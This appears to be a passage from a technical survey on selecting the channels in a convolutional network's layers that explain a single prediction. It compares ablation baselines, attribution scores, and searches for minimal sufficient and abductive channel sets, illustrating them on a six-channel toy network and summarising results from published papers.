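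Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. If two channels only ever take pairs of values within a circle of radius $r$, then combining the first value of the circle's rightmost point with the second value of its topmost point gives a pair that lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the circle. This is harmless if the rest of the network gives the same output anyway, but unfamiliar activations can also trigger computations that natural images don't. Another reason to start with the last layer is that a linear layer after pooling has no such computations, because each channel's effect is a fixed multiple of its activation.

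Experiments do not show that any one replacement is best. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that in their networks, including a ResNet-50, replacing activations with their mean hurt accuracy more than replacing them with zero, so they used zero throughout. Results were mixed for small networks without ReLUs in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018).

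Most recent comparisons of replacement values use architectures other than CNNs. In MambaVision, replacing activations with those from another image did significantly more damage than replacing them with the mean in seven of 12 blocks, but the ranking of the blocks barely changed (rank correlation 0.96). Kousar and Zia attribute the extra damage to the size of the change, since the activations for two random images differ by about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as one image's activations differ from the mean. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing 71% to 95% of the connections in larger language models reduced accuracy to below 0.4%, while replacing them with the mean left it at 14% to 68%.

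Zero can also be too lenient a replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test on transformers that keeps only the selected components and replaces the rest. With zeros, 33% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 3% when the replacements came from other inputs. Zeros also remove components that opposed the prediction, which makes the selected ones look stronger than they are. Likewise, when the six-channel network keeps channels 1 and 2 and the rest are set to zero, A scores 7 and B scores 4. The margin grows from 0.5 to 3, mainly because channel 4 no longer counts against A.

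For the last layer of a CNN with ReLUs, zero is a reasonable default for replacing a channel's values. Repeating the selection with the channel's mean and with its values from several other images takes little compute. A channel selected every time is a more reliable part of the explanation than one selected only with zeros.

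## Scoring channels one at a time and keeping the highest

The simplest way to select channels is to score each one for the given image and keep those with the highest scores. Most of the scores in this section date from before 2021 but are still used. For example, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) applies six such methods side by side to language models.

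### Six scores for one channel

The score that takes the least computation is the pooled activation $F_k$, which the network already produces. It measures how strongly the filter responded, but it is the same for every class and never negative after a ReLU. A channel that lowers the class score can therefore rank as high as one that raises it.

Gradient times activation takes the class into account. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and adds up the products:

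$$\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this score for every channel in the layer. It estimates how much the class score would fall if the channel went to zero, assuming that the rest of the network is linear all the way down. (The channel weight in Grad-CAM leaves out the activation, so it is not a contribution.)

Switching the channel off measures the fall directly:

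$$S_c(A) - S_c(A \text{ with channel } k \text{ at zero})$$

This takes one extra forward pass per channel through the later layers. Ablation-CAM, one of the methods in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), turns these drops into weights for a heatmap. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) reports that methods that need a pass per channel typically take hundreds of times longer than gradient-based ones.

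Integrated gradients average the gradient over a path instead of taking it at a single point. The program scales all activations in the layer from zero up to their values on the image and computes

$$\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\alpha A)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

The scores for a layer add up to the class score minus the class score with the whole layer set to zero. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) used 50 steps to approximate the integral for neurons in a VGG-16.

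The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the players. Here the players are channels. Let $S_c(T)$ be the class score when only the channels in $T$ are on. The value of channel $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{T \not\ni k} \frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[S_c(T\cup\{k\}) - S_c(T)\big]$$

The Shapley value of channel $k$ is the average amount the channel adds to the score when channels are switched on one by one, over all possible orders. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: a channel that never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable channels get equal values, the values add up to the total change in score, and the values for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate values. Computing it exactly requires a forward pass for every subset of channels, and a layer with 512 channels has about $10^{154}$ subsets. Programs therefore sample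 random orders or use other approximations.

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a unit $i$ with activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer receives from that layer the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) explain in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* that, without biases, every layer's relevance adds up to the class score because the fractions for each $j$ add up to one. A channel's score is the sum of the relevance at its positions, and computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) rank channels this way for single predictions in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a spotted woodpecker,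 the most relevant channel responded to dots.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a basic version of LRP equals gradient times input when all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. The same holds for a hidden layer, since the layers after it are themselves a network. Other versions of LRP treat positive and negative contributions differently and can produce different channel rankings.

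### When five of the six agree

When average pooling and a linear layer follow the feature maps and the reference value is zero, five methods give channel $k$ the same score, $w^c_k F_k$. Switching off the channel lowers the class score $S_c$ by this amount. Gradient times activation equals it because the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, and integrated gradients match because the gradient is constant along the path. The Shapley value is the same because the channel adds $w^c_k F_k$ to any set it joins. LRP assigns the channel the fraction $w^c_k F_k / S_c$ of $S_c$, which is also $w^c_k F_k$.

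The six-channel network therefore needs only one column for all five scores:

| Channel | Activation size | Other five scores, for A | Other five scores, for the margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

In the last layer of such a network, there is no reason to use a method that takes more computation than gradient times activation. The choice of target affects which channels rank highest much more than the choice of method does. The two highest channels are 1 and 2 for the score of A, but 2 and 5 for the margin.

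The sign of a channel's score also matters. In one of their two methods, Khakzar and colleagues rank neurons by the absolute value of gradient times activation. Under that rule, channels 2 and 4 tie for first place on the margin, although one counts for A and the other against it. The rule works for listing everything that influenced the prediction, but not for listing what supports it.

### Where they part

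The agreement ends when nonlinear layers follow the channels. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use two small functions to show this. One is $\min(1, a+b)$, where either of two channels is enough to reach the maximum output. The other is $\min(a, b)$, where the output needs both. The table lists the scores of $a$ and $b$, in that order, with zero as the reference:

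| Score | $\min(1, a+b)$ at $a=b=1$ | $\min(a, b)$ at $a=2$, $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Drop when switched off | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP (basic rule, ReLU network) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the first function, switching off $a$ leaves the output unchanged at $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, and so does switching off $b$. The gradient is also zero, because the sum is already past the cap. A program that discards channels with a score of zero would discard both, and the output would fall from 1 to 0. The Shapley value avoids this mistake. Whichever channel is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders. Integrated gradients also give each channel 0.5, since the gradient is 1 over the first half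 of the path and 0 over the second.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different scores for the second function. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to $b$ because it is always the smaller value along the path, even though the output would be zero without $a$. The Shapley value still splits the credit equally. Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone lowers the output by 1, so the drops add up to 2, twice the output.

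Real networks can behave like the capped function. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the pixels of photographs from zero up to their actual values and tracked an Inception network's output for the top class. For most images, the output had levelled off by the time the pixels reached a fifth of their actual values. The scores before softmax levelled off too, so softmax alone cannot explain the effect.

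Sharing the credit has its own drawback, because selection can then miss a feature that the prediction depends on. In an example from *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), a channel scores 0.5 when active alone, but only 0.25 when a second channel supplies the same evidence. If ten channels carry a feature between them, each may get a tenth of the credit and score too low to be kept.

### Comparing the scores with measured effects

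In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) compared several filter scores with the drop in the class score when a filter is removed, using 100 ImageNet photographs and an Inception network with 5,484 filters. Their own score, conductance, is related to integrated gradients and brightens the image from black instead of scaling the activations in one layer. The correlation with the measured drop was 0.07 for activation size, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation.

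The low figure for activation size is strong evidence against using it alone. The high figure for gradient times activation is weaker evidence, because removing filters one at a time is close to a coarse version of the same calculation, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out. In another test, they trained small classifiers on the five filters with the highest scores for a set of classes. Accuracy was 68.9% with conductance, 56.9% with gradient times activation and 46.5% with activation size.

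They also removed filters in order of conductance until the prediction changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16.

Scoring methods that use the same gradients can share the same errors, so agreement between them does not confirm that their scores are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a Shapley method, integrated gradients and gradient times input to explain a small classifier trained to recognize positive film reviews. The classifier's inputs were features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the language model GPT-2 Small. With a linear classifier, all three methods gave identical scores. With a nonlinear one, their rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing a feature in the language model, and none significantly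 predicted the effect's direction. The test was demanding, because the scores explained the added classifier while the interventions acted on the language model itself.

### Influence over a class of images

Influence-directed explanations, from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, average the gradient over a chosen set of images. They split the network at a layer, so that $h(x)$ gives the layer's activations $z$ for an image $x$ and $g$ computes the output from them. The influence of unit $j$ is

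$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

The user chooses the quantity of interest, $g$, and the distribution of interest, $P$. $g$ can be one class's output or the difference between two, and $P$ can be a single image, all images of a class or a whole dataset. When $g$ was the difference between the sports car and convertible outputs, the most influential channel in one VGG16 layer mostly highlighted the car's roof.

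Leino and colleagues tested influence on the first fully connected layer of VGG16, which has 4,096 units. For each of five classes, they kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence, set the rest to zero and measured what share of the class's images the reduced network recognized. Average recall rose from 0.46 for the full network to 0.81, compared with 0.57 when they chose units by activation. As few as 1% of the units were enough to match the full network when chosen by influence, while selection by activation needed at least half.

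These results support scoring channels by influence rather than activation size, but a reduced network that recognizes 71% of chainsaws does not explain well why the original recognizes only 14%. The researchers also tried many combinations of positive and negative units and kept those with the best recall, which favours improving the network over representing it faithfully.

A more basic problem for explaining a single prediction is that influence does not include the activation. In a linear layer, influence equals the weight, so the most influential channel for A in the six-channel network is channel 6, which is inactive. Leino and colleagues defend influence as a measure of sensitivity rather than a division of credit, and reject the requirement that scores add up to the output. That is reasonable for describing what a network has learned about a class, but to select channels for one image,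 the gradient should be multiplied by the activation.

### CausAdv and the drop in probability

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) switches off each filter in VGG16's last convolutional layer in turn and records how much the predicted class's probability drops. A filter is causal for the image if the probability drops, and non-causal otherwise. In the six-channel network, the probability drops by 0.547 without channel 2 and by 0.122 without channel 5, so both are causal. Switching off channel 4 raises the probability by 0.348, so channel 4 is non-causal. Channel 1 is also non-causal because it adds nothing to the margin.

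The method is meant to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. Debbi compared each image's list of drops with those of 1,000 prototypes, one for each class. For 4,211 of 6,000 unaltered photographs, the prototype of the predicted class was among the five most similar. After one attack, the basic iterative method, the predicted class's prototype was never among the five, because switching off a filter had no effect.

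The attack probably made the network so confident that removing one channel barely changed the probability, so an empty selection doesn't mean that those predictions had no causes. The pattern may be useful for detecting attacks, but selecting channels by drops in probability can return nothing when the network is most certain. Using drops in the margin would avoid this.

The label "causal" also depends on removing one filter at a time. In $\min(1, a+b)$, both channels would be labeled non-causal, although the output depends on them.

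### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply the Shapley value to all 17,216 filters of an Inception-v3 network. They score filters over a dataset, not for one image, because their method divides a measure of performance, such as accuracy, among the filters. They switch a filter off by fixing its output at its mean over validation images.

To limit computation, the method samples random orders in which to remove filters and stops each one when the network's performance has collapsed. It also tracks the uncertainty in every filter's value and continues sampling only the filters that might fall on either side of the cut-off for the top $k$. In a smaller network, this reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters.

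Removing the top 10 filters lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. The method was also better at finding filters that matter for a particular class than removing filters one at a time. For carousels, accuracy fell to 8% after removing the method's top 20 class-specific filters, compared with 40% after removing the top 20 chosen by conductance.

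A filter that is vital for ImageNet as a whole may matter little for one photograph. To explain a single prediction, the program can replace accuracy with the margin for that image and use only the channels of one layer as players. The formula allows this, and Ghorbani and Zou give accuracy on a single test point as an example of a performance measure. However, each random order of 512 channels takes up to 512 forward passes through the remaining layers, so 100 orders could take 51,200 passes for one image.

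### Where to cut the list

Once the channels are ranked, the next step is to decide how many to keep. The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number, such as the top five. This makes explanations equally long and easy to compare, but it ignores how the scores are distributed. A fixed score threshold lets the number of channels vary. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) uses a set Shapley value as the threshold, while CausAdv uses zero. A program can also add channels from the highest score down until they account for a chosen share of the total contribution, or stop where the scores drop sharply.

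These rules give different answers even for six channels:

| Rule | For A's score | For the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Two highest | {1, 2} | {2, 5} |
| Everything above zero | {1, 2, 3, 5} | {2, 5} |
| At least 80% of the positive total | {1, 2} | {2} |
| Largest gap between positive scores | {1, 2} | {2} |

A channel's share needs a clearly defined total. The positive contributions to the margin add up to 3.5, and channel 2 supplies 86% of them. But the margin is only 0.5, because channel 4 cancels most of the positive evidence, so channel 2 supplies 600% of the net total. Counting only positive contributions avoids shares above 100%, but the explanation should then mention the negative contributions it leaves out.

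In a real layer, keeping enough channels to cover a set share of the total score can also produce a very long list, as Dreyer and colleagues found for detection and segmentation networks. Cutting at a bend in the sorted scores gives a shorter list if a few channels stand out, but many curves fall smoothly, so the choice of bend is arbitrary. A share is the better default because it means the same thing for every image, but the list also needs a fixed maximum length if a person has to read it. None of these rules guarantees that the selected channels alone would preserve the prediction.

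### Why the best single channels need not form the best set

Ranking is enough when the last layer is linear, the rival class is fixed and the reference is zero. The margin of any subset is then the sum of its channels' scores (apart from the bias), so the $k$ highest-scoring channels give the largest margin that any $k$ channels can.

Keeping the highest-scoring channels can fail when there is a second rival. Suppose channels $p$ and $q$ each add 3 to A's margin over B and nothing to its margin over C, while $r$ adds 1 to both. Ranking by the margin over B selects $p$ and $q$, which leaves A tied with C. Selecting $p$ and $r$ instead puts A ahead of both rivals.

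Redundancy causes the same problem in earlier layers. Suppose the output is $\min(1, a+b) + 0.4c$ and all three channels are at 1, which gives 1.4. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Keeping the two highest, $a$ and $b$, gives 1, whereas keeping $a$ and $c$ gives the full 1.4. Scoring each channel by how much the output drops when only that channel is switched off ranks $c$ first, because removing only $a$ or only $b$ changes nothing. But $c$ alone gives 0.4, less than the 1 that $a$ alone gives. Both methods score channels individually, but the value of a set also depends on how much its members overlap.

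One response is to score groups of units. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) arranges a layer's units in a tree, with strongly correlated units in the same branch. Starting with the whole layer, it tests whether each cluster carries information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks, and it tests the cluster's branches only if the cluster passes. Near-duplicate units often fail individually because each carries information that the other already supplies, but they can pass as a cluster. The procedure was developed for a convolutional network that predicts DNA activity. It also limits the probability of any false discovery in a layer, but this guarantee applies to a population of inputs, so a cluster that passes is only a candidate for explaining a particular prediction.

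## Searching for the smallest set that keeps the prediction

Scoring channels one at a time never checks whether the highest-scoring ones would produce the prediction without the others. A search does check this. The program switches off every channel outside a candidate set, runs the later layers, and looks for the smallest set that passes. If $f(S)$ is the network's output when only the channels in $S$ are on, the task is

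$$\min_{S}\ |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(S) \ge \tau$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of channels in the set and $\tau$ is a threshold the user chooses. The output $f$ can be a class score, a probability or a margin, and this choice can completely change which set the search finds.

### One network, several smallest sets

Suppose the six-channel network only has to keep predicting A, with a tie counting as a lost prediction. Channel 2 is enough on its own, since it gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 0. Now suppose A's score has to stay at 6.5 or more. No single channel is enough, because channel 1 adds the most to A's score and it adds only 4. Channels 1 and 2 together reach 7, and no other pair reaches 6.5.

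The explanation is {2} under one criterion and {1, 2} under the other, because channel 1 adds nothing to the margin. A "smallest sufficient set" means little unless the criterion is stated with it.

Keeping the label is a lenient criterion, since 32 of the 64 subsets leave A ahead. Channel 5 also passes alone, with 0.5 for A and 0 for B, which is exactly the original margin. A program that returned {5} would have found a smallest set, but its user would not learn about channel 2, which contributes six times as much to the margin. When several sets tie for smallest, choosing the one with the largest margin avoids this result.

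### Why nobody tries every subset

In a linear last layer, ranking the channels gives the best set for a class score or a fixed rival, so the program only has to add channels from the top until they reach the threshold. In earlier layers, it has to test whole sets.

Trying every subset is easy with six channels but impractical with 512, and starting with the smallest sets helps only if the set being sought is very small. There are 130,816 pairs, about 22 million triples and about 288 billion sets of five. Testing the sets of five for one image would take nine years at a thousand runs per second. *ThiNet* (2017), which permanently removes channels to make a network faster, involves a similar selection problem over a whole dataset. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

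One way to avoid testing sets is to score each activation separately. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) looks for a limited number of single activations that keep the output as close as possible to the original. It approximates the joint effect of removing many activations by the sum of their separate effects, and estimates each separate effect by the absolute value of gradient times activation. This replaces an exponential search with one backward pass, but the result is again a ranking of activations.

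In the six-channel network, this ranking puts channels 2 and 4 first for the margin, but A and B tie when only those two channels are kept. Keeping only channels 1 and 5 instead would have left the margin at exactly 0.5.

### Greedy search

A greedy search tests actual sets of channels, changing one channel at a time. The forward version starts with every channel off, tries turning on each one, keeps the one that raises the output most, and repeats. *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2017) uses this version to find feature maps that together recognize a concept. The search stops when no remaining map improves the recognition score by more than 0.01.

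Forward search has trouble with channels that work only in combination. Suppose the output is $\min(a,b) + 0.4c$, all three channels equal 1, and the threshold is 1. Adding $a$ or $b$ first gains nothing, so the search selects $c$, after which adding either $a$ or $b$ alone still gains nothing. If the search stops when the gain is small, it ends with an output of 0.4. If it continues until the output reaches the threshold, it selects all three channels, although $a$ and $b$ alone reach 1.

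The backward version starts with every channel on. In the example it first removes $c$, which lowers the output from 1.4 to 1, and correctly arrives at $\{a, b\}$. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, prefer this direction for the same reason: each test includes all the remaining features, so their interactions count. They select parts of the input, such as pixels or words, but the procedure carries over to channels:

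1. Switch off the channel whose loss lowers the output least. Repeat until no channel is left, and record the order.
2. Go back through the record from the end, switching channels on again until the output reaches the threshold. These channels are the sufficient subset.
3. To look for a second subset, set the first one aside and search the rest. Stop when the remaining channels together no longer reach the threshold.

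With the margin as the output, the procedure switches off channel 4 of the six-channel network first, then channels 1, 3 and 6 in any order, then 5, then 2. Switching channel 2 back on is enough to restore A. Step 3 ends immediately because the network predicts B with the other five channels on. Channel 5 passes alone, but the procedure never reports {5} because it tests the remaining channels with channel 4 still on.

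A search that stops when the prediction first changes can miss a later recovery, because the output can fall below the threshold and then rise above it again as more channels are removed. In the six-channel network, channels 2 and 4 together only tie, but channel 2 without channel 4 wins by 3.

Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single member of the resulting set makes the output fall below the threshold. Otherwise, the next step of the search would have found a smaller set that meets the threshold. The result is also the smallest such set that the search visited, but a smaller one may exist among those it didn't visit.

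For a layer of 512 channels, the full backward search takes 512 + 511 + … + 1 = 131,328 runs, though a graphics processor can run all of a step's candidates at once. A forward search that stops at ten channels takes 5,075. Forward search is therefore useful when a quick answer with very few channels is enough, while backward search is a better fit when channels are likely to depend on each other.

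#### Cheaper passes and weaker guarantees

A program can also go through the channels once in a fixed order and drop every channel whose removal leaves the prediction intact. This takes only one run per channel, but the explanation can depend on the order. In the six-channel network, going from channel 1 to channel 6 leaves {2}, while going from 6 to 1 leaves {5}. In the second case, the program tests channel 5 while channel 4 is still on, so it has to keep channel 5 and can then drop channel 2.

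"Minimal" has several meanings in this literature. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four:

| Kind of minimal set | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one member is indispensable to the set |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one member breaks the set |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of members breaks the set |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller set works |

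A binary search finds a quasi-minimal set. The number of tests it needs grows logarithmically with the number of components, so 512 channels take around ten. Repeating passes until no single component can be removed without changing the prediction guarantees a locally minimal set, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components.

In a toy example from the same paper, two components carry identical signals that cancel each other, and a third carries the answer. The set of all three is locally minimal because removing either of the first two leaves an uncancelled signal that spoils the output, and removing the third loses the answer. Removing the first two together does no harm, but a search that removes one component at a time cannot find this smaller set.

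Two shortcuts developed for pixels and image regions would also suit channels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) orders the candidates for removal by their gradients, which takes one backward pass instead of a separate run for each candidate. The final set is still guaranteed to be sufficient, but it may be larger than the full search would find. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) removes large regions first and smaller ones as the search narrows. For channels, groups of maps with similar activations could replace the regions.

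### Extremal perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid removing channels one by one. They give each channel a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the activations at all of its positions. Because these numbers, the mask $m$, can change gradually, the program can use gradients to adjust all of them at once. For a chosen number of channels $a$, it looks for

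$$m_a = \arg\max_m\ S_c(m \odot A) - \lambda R_a(m)$$

where $S_c(m \odot A)$ is the class score that the later layers compute from the masked feature maps. The second term penalizes masks of the wrong size:

$$R_a(m) = \lVert \mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2$$

The program sorts the mask's values from smallest to largest and penalizes any difference from $r_a$, a list of zeros followed by $a$ ones. The penalty is zero only if $a$ channels are fully on and all others are fully off.

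With six channels and $a = 2$, $r_a$ is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with the sorted values (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) has a penalty of 0.1, while a mask that keeps a third of every channel has a penalty of about 1.33. The penalty therefore favours the first mask, whose values are all close to 0 or 1. A penalty on the sum, which is a common way to make masks small, would be the same for both masks because both add up to 2.

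The penalty also lets the user pick the size of the set directly. With a penalty on the sum, the user picks a multiplier $\lambda$, which is hard to interpret, and gets whatever size results from the trade-off between score and sparsity. Here $\lambda$ only has to be large enough to enforce the chosen size. Fong and colleagues raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150 of 300 optimization steps.

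To find the smallest sufficient size, they repeat the optimization for several values of $a$ and take

$$a^* = \min\{a : S_c(m_a \odot A) \ge S_c(A)\}$$

The retained score therefore has to reach the score on the unaltered image. In the six-channel network, this rule gives $a^* = 2$ and selects {1, 2}. The rule checks only the predicted class's score, so a program should check the label separately. If the mask switches off a channel that lowered another class's score, that class can overtake the predicted class.

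Fong and colleagues applied the method to inception4d, a layer in the 2014 CNN GoogLeNet. The layer has 528 channels, each a 14×14 grid, and more convolutions follow it. They tested 21 set sizes from 1 to 528 channels, which takes 6,300 optimization steps per image. In their main example, 25 channels, fewer than 5%, were enough to reach the original score.

Twenty-five channels is a short list for a layer in the middle of a network, but it is only an upper bound on the smallest size. The sweep goes from 20 to 25, so a set of 21 to 24 channels might also have passed. Gradient steps may miss the best mask of a given size, so the failure at 20 doesn't prove that every set of 20 fails. The mask also removes evidence against the class, which makes the original score easier to reach.

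Fong and colleagues display the selected channels through feature inversion. The program creates an image $I$ whose activations line up as closely as possible with the masked activations of the original photograph $x$:

$$I^* = \arg\max_I\ \big(m_{a^*} \odot A(x)\big) \cdot A(I)$$

The dot product multiplies matching activations and adds up the products. Repeating the process with the unmasked activations produces a second image. Patterns that stand out in the first image but not in the second indicate what the selected channels encode. The first image doesn't show the photograph with the other features removed, because a channel with a mask value of zero drops out of the sum, and the image can activate that channel to any degree without affecting the result.

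They also averaged the masks over all validation images of a class and took the channel with the highest average as the most important for that class. Inverted images of two such channels look specific to their classes.

The evidence for the channel masks consists of such examples, and the paper's quantitative tests cover only pixel masks. In one of those tests, the score rose steadily with the size of the pixel mask for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. The main paper doesn't measure how often a small channel mask suffices across images or how stable the selected channels are, and it doesn't test whether a greedy search would find smaller sets. The method defines the search clearly, but one example with 25 channels can't show that predictions usually depend on so few.

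### Distillation guided routing

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, search all convolutional layers of a network at the same time. They multiply each channel by a gate $\lambda_k$ that cannot be negative, and minimize

$$L\big(p,\, p_\lambda\big) + \gamma \sum_k \lambda_k$$

where $p$ holds the original class probabilities, $p_\lambda$ holds those of the gated network, and $L$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the two move apart. The name comes from distillation, a technique that trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The sum is a sparsity penalty that pushes gates toward zero, and $\gamma$, set to 0.05, controls its strength.

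All gates start at 1. The program takes 30 gradient steps on one image and resets any negative gate to zero after each step. It saves the gates with the lowest loss among those that still give the original label. If no step preserves the label, it returns every gate to 1. Channels whose gates end above zero form what Wang and colleagues call the critical routing path.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the paths in a VGG-16 contained 13.51% of its channels on average. According to the paper's supplementary material, the averages were 22.43% for AlexNet, an older CNN, and 12.02% for a ResNet-50, where the gates covered only the outputs of its 16 blocks. The method preserves the top label by design. The share of photographs whose true class was among VGG-16's five highest scores fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%.

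VGG-16 has about 4,000 convolutional channels, so at these percentages a typical path still contains more than 500. That number is hard to compare with Fong and colleagues' 25 channels, which come from a single layer and a single example.

Wang and colleagues report that two greedy methods kept about 89% of VGG-16's channels, but the comparison isn't a fair test of greedy search. Both methods ranked channels by the size of their weights or activations, regardless of the class, and removed 2% at a time. They also stopped as soon as the label changed, which Carter and colleagues advise against.

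A stronger result comes from switching off channels on the path while leaving the rest of the network on. Removing the 1% with the largest gates, about five channels in the whole network, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84%. The gates evidently identify some channels that matter a lot, but this is little evidence about the hundreds of others on the path.

The gates can rise as high as 10, so the search can amplify channels as well as remove them. In the six-channel network, a gate of 2 on channel 5 would double its contribution, and the selected set could then keep the prediction only because that channel was amplified. The result also depends on the gates' starting value. Khakzar and colleagues found that searches of this kind can select units that were inactive on the original image. Rerunning the network with every selected gate set to 1 would show whether the channels suffice without amplification.

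A "minimal" explanation that lists channels may come from a search over pixels rather than channels. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) learns a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction, then runs the masked image through the network and keeps the channels with the most activation. The number of channels kept is a setting, not a result of the search.

### Sets that work whatever the other channels do

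All these searches test a set with the remaining channels off. The definition from formal logic is stricter because the selected channels must preserve the prediction under every on/off combination of the others. An abductive explanation is a subset-minimal set that meets this definition. A contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set whose removal changes the prediction while the other channels stay on.

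Channel 2 alone fails the stricter test because turning on channel 4 as well reduces the margin to 3 − 3 = 0, so A is no longer ahead. Channel 5 alone also fails. Channels 2 and 5 together pass because their margin of 3.5 is still positive after channel 4 subtracts 3, and the remaining channels don't change it. The only abductive explanation is therefore {2, 5}, a third answer for the same image.

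The contrastive explanations are {2} and {5}. Without channel 2 the network predicts B, and without channel 5 the classes tie. The abductive explanation contains both channels because an abductive set must include at least one member of every contrastive set. Otherwise, someone could change the prediction by switching off a whole contrastive set without touching the abductive one.

*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) uses this relationship to limit how much larger the explanation a search finds can be than the smallest one. The method is applied to input features of small networks that classify digits and clothing. It relies on a verifier, a program that can prove that changing the features outside the explanation cannot alter the prediction. One thread tries removing each feature in turn and leaves it out if the proof still holds, which takes one query per feature. A second thread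 collects single features and pairs that can change the prediction, then computes the fewest features needed to include at least one from each. If the first thread ends with seven features and the second shows that at least five are necessary, the explanation is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest one. For the six-channel network, the two contrastive explanations prove that any abductive one needs at least two channels.

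Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation. Even if each channel can only be on or off, fixing ten channels in a layer of 512 leaves $2^{502}$ settings of the others to check. Hadad and colleagues instead prove results for continuous ranges of activations, but their experiments use the small vision networks that are standard in verification research.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) give up part of the proof to make the search faster. They search over named concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", each represented as a direction in a layer's activations. They get these directions from the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and map them to networks such as ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They switch a concept off by changing the activations so that its strength falls to zero.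 Their vocabularies have 150 to 300 concepts, so the search is similar in size to one over a layer's channels.

Three algorithms search for explanations. The first tests each concept alone, then every pair. The second proposes a set that includes a member of every contrastive explanation found so far, tests it, and shrinks either that set or its complement by removing concepts one at a time. It repeats this for up to 250 rounds, using each result to improve the next proposal. The third works on a group of images with the same outcome, such as all trucks that the network misclassified. It takes explanations found for some of these images and tests them on others in the group.

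The speed comes from assuming monotonicity, which means that switching on another concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. If this holds, one run with all other concepts off is enough, and there is no need to check every setting. In the six-channel network, channel 4 violates the assumption, so the single-run check would wrongly accept {2}.

Canizales and colleagues measured how often the assumption holds. They took explanations that had passed, switched on ten random concepts one after another, and checked the prediction each time. The prediction stayed the same in 52.52% to 99.12% of checks, depending on the network and the group of images. An abductive explanation from this method therefore guarantees the prediction when all other concepts are off, but gives only a probability for other settings.

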